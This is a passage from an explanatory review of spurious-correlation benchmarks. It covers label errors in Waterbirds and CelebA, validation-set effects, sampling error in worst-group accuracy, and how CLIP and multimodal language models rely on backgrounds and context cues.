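Some background labels are also doubtful. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows pictures labelled "water" that consist mostly of vegetation or sand. A landbird in such a picture counts as a minority example although its background looks like land. The paper's method infers the groups from the images. It beat Group DRO with the official group labels on Waterbirds but not on the other datasets, and the paper suggests that the doubtful labels are the reason.

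### Hair colour and gender labels in CelebA

The CelebA labels came from a commercial labelling company, and nobody has published how it assigned them. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the images to see how consistently people can judge such attributes. The two labellers disagreed about blond hair in 101 images and about "male" in 23. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face. The official labels contradicted each other on blond hair in 112 of these pairs and on "male" in 12.

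Even at these rates, mislabeled images from a large group can make up much of a small group. The test set has 7,535 men labeled non-blond and 180 labeled blond. If 1% of the non-blond men were mislabeled as blond, they would make up about 75 of the 180.

Errors in the gender label could have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues rechecked 500 images labelled "male" and judged 4.2% of the labels to be wrong. At that rate, about 320 of the 7,715 test images labelled "male" show women. If 20% of these women were blond, like the other women in the test set, they would account for about 65 of the 180 "blond men". The real number may be much lower, since the company may have mislabelled mainly women with short or hidden hair. Nobody appears to have checked those 180 images, which determine most of the worst-group scores on CelebA.

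Bell and colleagues raise a different objection that would remain even if the labels were more accurate. The attribute "male" records how an annotator perceived someone, and it allows only two values. They argue that using it reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and conclude that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking.

### How the validation set affects the result

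Researchers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does on Waterbirds. This requires group labels for the validation images, even if training doesn't use any. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list CelebA results for three methods with and without these labels. Among these methods, LfF gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network finds hard, and CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the share of images that the network fits worst.

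| Method | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| ERM | – | 47.2% |

Without the labels, all three methods do worse than ERM. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the labels, which a practitioner can't collect without already knowing the spurious feature. Some methods don't need them. MaskTune hides the parts of each training image that a variant of Grad-CAM ranks highest, then trains the network for one more pass. It reached 78.0% without any group labels. Garg and colleagues choose their settings by the worst accuracy among groups their method infers.

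The mix of groups in the validation set also affects how reliably researchers can choose settings. The standard Waterbirds validation set has about 133 waterbirds on land, while Holstege and colleagues' skewed version has 13. If a researcher compared 16 settings that each had a true accuracy of 80% on this group, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 86% on 133 images by luck, and about 97% on 13. Real settings tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect, but choosing by 13 images would still be close to choosing at random. Holstege and colleagues instead chose the settings for ERM and whitening by accuracy averaged over the two classes, which doesn't need group labels.

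DFR is even more sensitive to the validation set, because it fits the last layer on those images. Luo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 62.8% on CelebA with the usual group-balanced set, while other papers report about 87%. They attribute the low score partly to the random choice of images, since balancing the groups discards most images from the larger groups. Drawing several balanced samples and averaging the resulting classifiers, as Holstege and colleagues do, should make the result more stable.

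### Sampling error

If a network has a true accuracy of $p$ on a group, and the test set contains $n$ images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The smallest group in the CelebA test set is blond men, with 180 images. If a network classifies 90% of them correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/180} = 0.022$, or 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. The Waterbirds test set has about 640 images of waterbirds on land, so the standard error at the same accuracy is 1.2 points.

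Papers usually report a smaller margin of error. Jo and colleagues give 90.4 ± 0.3% for their hierarchical method on CelebA and 89.3 ± 1.3% for Group DRO. These ranges show how much each score varied over three training runs, all tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men, but not how much it would change with photographs of 180 other blond men. The 1.1-point difference between the two methods amounts to about two photographs.

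Testing both methods on the same photographs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. But if each method got ten right that the other got wrong, the standard error of the difference would still be $\sqrt{20}/180$, or 2.5 points. Reducing the standard error of a single score to half a point would take 3,600 photographs of blond men, and CelebA has 1,749 in total.

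### What a high score supports

Worst-group accuracy covers one kind of change between training and use, in which the proportions of the groups change but the images within each group stay similar. The modified datasets of Jo and colleagues, described earlier, change the images within the minority group. The blond men wear glasses in the test set but not in the training set, and the waterbirds on land are of different species in the two sets. PDE, one of the methods they tested, starts training on a small set balanced across groups and gradually adds the rest of the training data.

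| Method | CelebA, standard | CelebA, changed minority | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, changed minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| DFR on training images | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

PDE had the highest score on standard CelebA and lost about 35 points. Its accuracy after the change had a spread of 11.2 points between runs, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain, but every method lost at least 18 points. The drops on Waterbirds are smaller, and the table understates them because only the changed version has corrected species labels. With corrected labels in both versions, Group DRO falls from 94.1% to 91.7%.

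The CelebA change may make the minority group unfamiliar and also create a second spurious correlation. If no blond man in the training set wears glasses but some other men do, glasses become evidence against blond hair in men. The group labels record only hair colour and gender, so researchers can't use them to detect this correlation.

High worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore evidence only that the network's predictions of hair colour stay accurate when the correlation with gender changes, provided that the people in each group look like those in the training set. It doesn't show that the network would ignore glasses, or that the same method would work on a different dataset.

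Other benchmarks test some of the missing conditions. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the scene behind the car and an object beside it, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes it as much more challenging than CelebA. Standard tests also leave out mislabelling concentrated in the minority groups. In their 2026 paper on label noise, Jo and colleagues found that it substantially weakens even a method designed for noisy labels. If many of CelebA's "blond men" are mislabelled, the standard dataset already has some of this problem.

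For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. On eight datasets, they compared this rule with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Their rule matched or beat both alternatives on five datasets, but most of the gains were under a point. On MetaShift it selected LISA, which scored 72.3%, while sampling the groups equally scored 80.0%.

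## Do pretrained vision-language models make the same errors?

The networks in the previous sections were trained on Waterbirds or CelebA, so their errors could come from the correlations in those training sets. CLIP can classify the same test images without training on either dataset. Its image encoder $\phi_I$ and text encoder $\phi_T$ turn images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training on millions of captioned images, mostly from the web, moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

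To classify a bird, a user writes a prompt $t_y$ for each class $y$, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose prompt best matches the image $x$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \phi_I(x) \cdot \phi_T(t_y)$$

In zero-shot classification, CLIP is not trained on the planted 95% correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds. If it does worse on mismatched backgrounds, the likely cause is its web training data, in which photographs of ducks usually show water. Zero-shot tests on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore measure reliance on natural correlations of unknown strength.

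### Zero-shot accuracy

The table gives results from *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). ViT-L/14 is the larger of the two vision transformers (ViTs).

| CLIP model | Waterbirds: worst group (average) | CelebA: worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% (80.6%) | 69.7% (81.6%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% (68.5%) | 78.9% (84.3%) |
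| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% (83.7%) | 73.4% (81.2%) |

On Waterbirds, these worst-group accuracies are lower than those of most networks trained with ERM. On CelebA they are much higher than ERM's 41% to 48%, so the usual failure on blond men seems to come mainly from CelebA's training set. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, that CLIP wasn't less accurate on blond men. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues identify dark-haired men as a worst group, although a network that relied on gender would tend to classify them correctly.

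The low scores on Waterbirds have more than one cause, as the accuracies that Yang, Nushi and colleagues report for each group show.

| CLIP model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 99.3% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 55.6% |

The ViT has the lower worst-group accuracy, but the background affects it less. A mismatched background lowers its accuracy by 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for the ResNet. Its main problem is that it rarely predicts "waterbird", even when the bird is on water, perhaps because captions usually name the species instead. A low zero-shot score can reflect a class name that the model matches poorly to images, as well as reliance on the background.

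Percentage points exaggerate the ViT's advantage on landbirds, because its accuracy on land backgrounds is close to 100%. A water background divides the odds of a correct answer by about 17 for the ResNet and 15 for the ViT, which is nearly the same effect. For waterbirds, a land background divides the odds by about 8 for the ResNet and 2.4 for the ViT.

### Correcting the scores with reference images

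Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that CLIP places common kinds of image near the centre of its embedding space and rare kinds further out. Comparing an image with a prompt ignores this structure. Their method, density-aware translation (DAT), also checks whether the image resembles other members of each group:

1. Collect the same number of reference images from each group. On Waterbirds this is 56 training images per group, which uses every waterbird on land. In larger groups, choose images whose average embedding is close to the group's average.
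2. Compare the test image with a prompt for each group $g$, such as "a photo of a landbird in water". This gives a similarity $s_g$.
3. Find the test image's ten nearest reference images in the group. Divide its distance to the tenth by each neighbour's distance to its own tenth neighbour, and average the ratios. The result, $D_g$, is near 1 for a typical image and larger for an outlier.
4. Reduce the similarity for groups in which the image is an outlier: $\tilde{s}_g = s_g / D_g^{\lambda}$. The strength $\lambda$ is 10 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA.
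5. For each class, average the corrected group scores with the similarity to the plain class prompt. Predict the class with the highest score, counting both the group scores and these averages.

For example, suppose an image of a landbird on water has a similarity of 0.26 to "waterbird in water" and 0.25 to "landbird in water", with outlier scores of 1.05 and 1.02. The corrected similarities are $0.26/1.05^{10} = 0.16$ and $0.25/1.02^{10} = 0.21$, so the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird".

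The theory behind DAT assumes that $D_g$ rises as images like the test image become rarer in the group. This is doubtful, because $D_g$ compares distances only with those of nearby images and can be close to 1 in a uniformly sparse region. The explanation also fits landbirds on water, which look typical of their own group as the method requires, better than it fits waterbirds on land. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that waterbirds on land look less typical of their own group than of landbirds on water, which should push the prediction towards the wrong class.

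Earlier methods correct the embeddings without comparing images with a reference set. Orth-Cali removes the background's direction from the text embeddings. RoboShot uses a language model to identify features that might mislead CLIP, then removes the corresponding directions from the image embedding. TIE shifts the image embedding along the direction of a prompt that describes the background. It requires each test image's background as input, while a variant, TIE\*, predicts the background with CLIP. DAT\* similarly predicts the backgrounds of the reference images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared all these methods on CLIP ViT-L/14.

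| Method | Waterbirds: worst group (average) | CelebA: worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9% (83.7%) | 73.4% (81.2%) |
| Background or gender named in the prompts | 10.4% (56.1%) | 68.9% (77.9%) |
| Orth-Cali | 58.9% (86.3%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| RoboShot | 45.2% (64.4%) | 82.6% (85.5%) |
| TIE\* | 61.6% (79.0%) | 82.0% (84.3%) |
| TIE | 78.8% (84.1%) | 84.6% (86.2%) |
| DAT\* | 79.8% (87.9%) | 84.9% (86.5%) |
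| DAT | 83.3% (89.6%) | 84.9% (86.5%) |

DAT's advantage on Waterbirds is clear, but its lead over TIE on CelebA is far smaller than the sampling error. With the smaller ViT-B/32, DAT didn't help on CelebA (78.5%, against 78.9% without correction), while TIE reached 82.6%.

DAT needs 224 Waterbirds images labelled for both bird and background, and DAT\* still needs the bird labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses similar information. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT zero-shot because CLIP's weights never change, but DAT's scores don't show what CLIP can do without labelled examples.

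### Changing the encoder

A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 51.3% for a CLIP model and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same kind and size.

The paper attributes such errors to how these models combine objects and backgrounds. The embedding of a composite picture was close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP. Networks trained on ImageNet labels scored between 0.72 and 0.75. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because all the image embeddings of models like CLIP point in broadly similar directions. If any two images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, a picture unrelated to the object and background would still score 0.76 on this test.

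The paper's remedy is to paste each object onto many random backgrounds, average the embeddings, and train the encoder to produce that average whatever the background. This raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy to 72.1% for CLIP but only 59.1% for SigLIP 2. A linear classifier trained on the new encoder's embeddings reached over 90% for both, even when every background in the classifier's training set matched its bird. The method needs cut-out objects and, according to the paper, wouldn't work on CelebA.

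### Missed and hallucinated objects

Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o-mini, answer questions about pictures in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether the surroundings of an object affect these answers:

1. Ask GPT-4 for things that often appear near the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and filter out any that are part of it.
2. Run an object detector on a large set of images and rank them by how confidently it finds each cue.
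3. Take the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking, and ask the model in three different wordings whether the object is present.
4. Subtract the share of "yes" answers at the bottom of the ranking from the share at the top, and keep the cue with the largest difference.

On images that contain the object, the difference measures how much more often the model misses it when the cue is absent. On images without the object, the difference measures how much more often the model hallucinates it when the cue is present. The table gives the results on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes.

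| Model | Object recognised, with cue → without | Object hallucinated, with cue → without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3% → 80.1% | 13.5% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% → 86.4% | 6.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% → 80.0% | 18.1% → 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.6% → 79.6% | 21.8% → 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% → 67.6% | 11.2% → 1.4% |

All five models show both effects, but choosing the largest difference probably exaggerates their size. Suppose a model recognised an object in 88% of images whatever surrounded it. With 100 images at each end, the largest of 20 independent differences would average almost 9 points by chance. The exaggeration is smaller for real cues because they share images. A comparison with a random baseline also indicated that the differences aren't just chance. Measuring the chosen cue again on new images would remove the bias.

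Hosseini and colleagues also warn against using the results to compare models directly. Qwen3.5 has a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but a larger one on a subset of ImageNet (13.8 against 6.7).

Part of the problem comes from the image encoder. Simple classifiers fitted to encoder features, with no language model involved, were also less accurate on images without the cue. The average drop was about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same dataset.

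They also tried Waterbirds, giving the models a list of the birds that count as waterbirds.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 77.4% | 13.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama | 70.9% | 39.0% | 79.9% | 94.3% |

Hosseini and colleagues caution that pretrained vision-language models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because its pasted pictures are unlike their training images, rather than because the background misleads them. Pasting alone can't explain the gaps between matching and mismatched backgrounds, since the birds are pasted in both cases, but the mismatched pictures may be even less like the training images.

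On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognised blond hair in 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. Its lowest accuracy was 74.8%, on women labelled non-blond. In many of the cases where its answer differed from the label, the hair colour is ambiguous even to people.

### The effect of the training method

Models like CLIP differ from ordinary classifiers in both their data and their training method. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku et al., 2025; journal version April 2026) compares training methods while keeping the architecture fixed, but doesn't test CLIP. It compares three transformers: one trained on labels, one trained with DINO to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, and one trained with MAE to fill in missing parts of images.

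A vision transformer can run with some of its patches missing, so Kang and colleagues removed patches instead of covering them with unfamiliar grey squares, as ordinary occlusion does. They removed one of the 196 patches at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

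| ImageNet pictures | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one network wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On pictures that all three networks classified correctly, DINO relied much less than the other two on patches outside the box. The training method can evidently change how much a network relies on the surroundings, but the three networks differed little on harder pictures, where errors are common.

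The ratio is an imperfect measure of spurious reliance. Some boxes don't cover the whole object, and the classes with the highest ratios include very small objects such as ping-pong balls, where context may be legitimately useful. Like per-pixel scores, single-patch scores can miss the combined effect of a large background.

### Do scale and reasoning help?

The evidence on model size is mixed. CLIP's largest version was less affected by the background than its ResNet-50 version, but not more accurate in the worst group. The two models differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

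Recent models of moderate size still showed large gaps in tests from August 2026. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted images by whether they contained an object and a cue associated with it, then asked whether the object was present. Worst-group accuracy was 46.3% for Qwen3-VL 8B, 47.5% for Qwen3.5 9B and 32.0% for the older LLaVA 1.6 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. Fine-tuning each model to stop answering "yes" when only the cue was present raised these scores to between 59% and 63%. On MM-SpuBench, a separate test of spurious cues, Qwen3.5 scored 60.1%, barely above LLaVA's 59.7%, while Qwen3-VL scored 73.8%.

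Explicit reasoning has not clearly fixed the problem either. Hosseini and colleagues asked three models to describe the picture before saying whether it contained the object. The table shows how much the two gaps changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Recognition gap, direct question → description first | Hallucination gap, direct question → description first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.2 → 12.9 | 8.3 → 3.6 |
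| Llama 3.2 | 10.4 → 10.8 | 8.8 → 4.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 6.2 → 17.3 | 10.4 → 4.8 |

Having the models describe the picture first roughly halved the hallucination gap, but it more than doubled the recognition gap in two of them. They may simply have become more reluctant to answer "yes" to anything they hadn't mentioned. A different prompt, which asked for a description of all objects and warned about misleading backgrounds, increased the hallucination gap in all three models.

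Unlike these models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were built for long reasoning. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested them and other such models, and found that more reasoning effort often lowered accuracy or brought no further gain. This is only indirect evidence about spurious cues, because the task was to find spatial inconsistencies.

Published results for the largest 2026 models on Waterbirds, CelebA or SpurLens are hard to find, and it's unclear whether these models have the same gaps. Running the background-swap test described earlier on them would show whether they do, and repeating it at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether reasoning helps.
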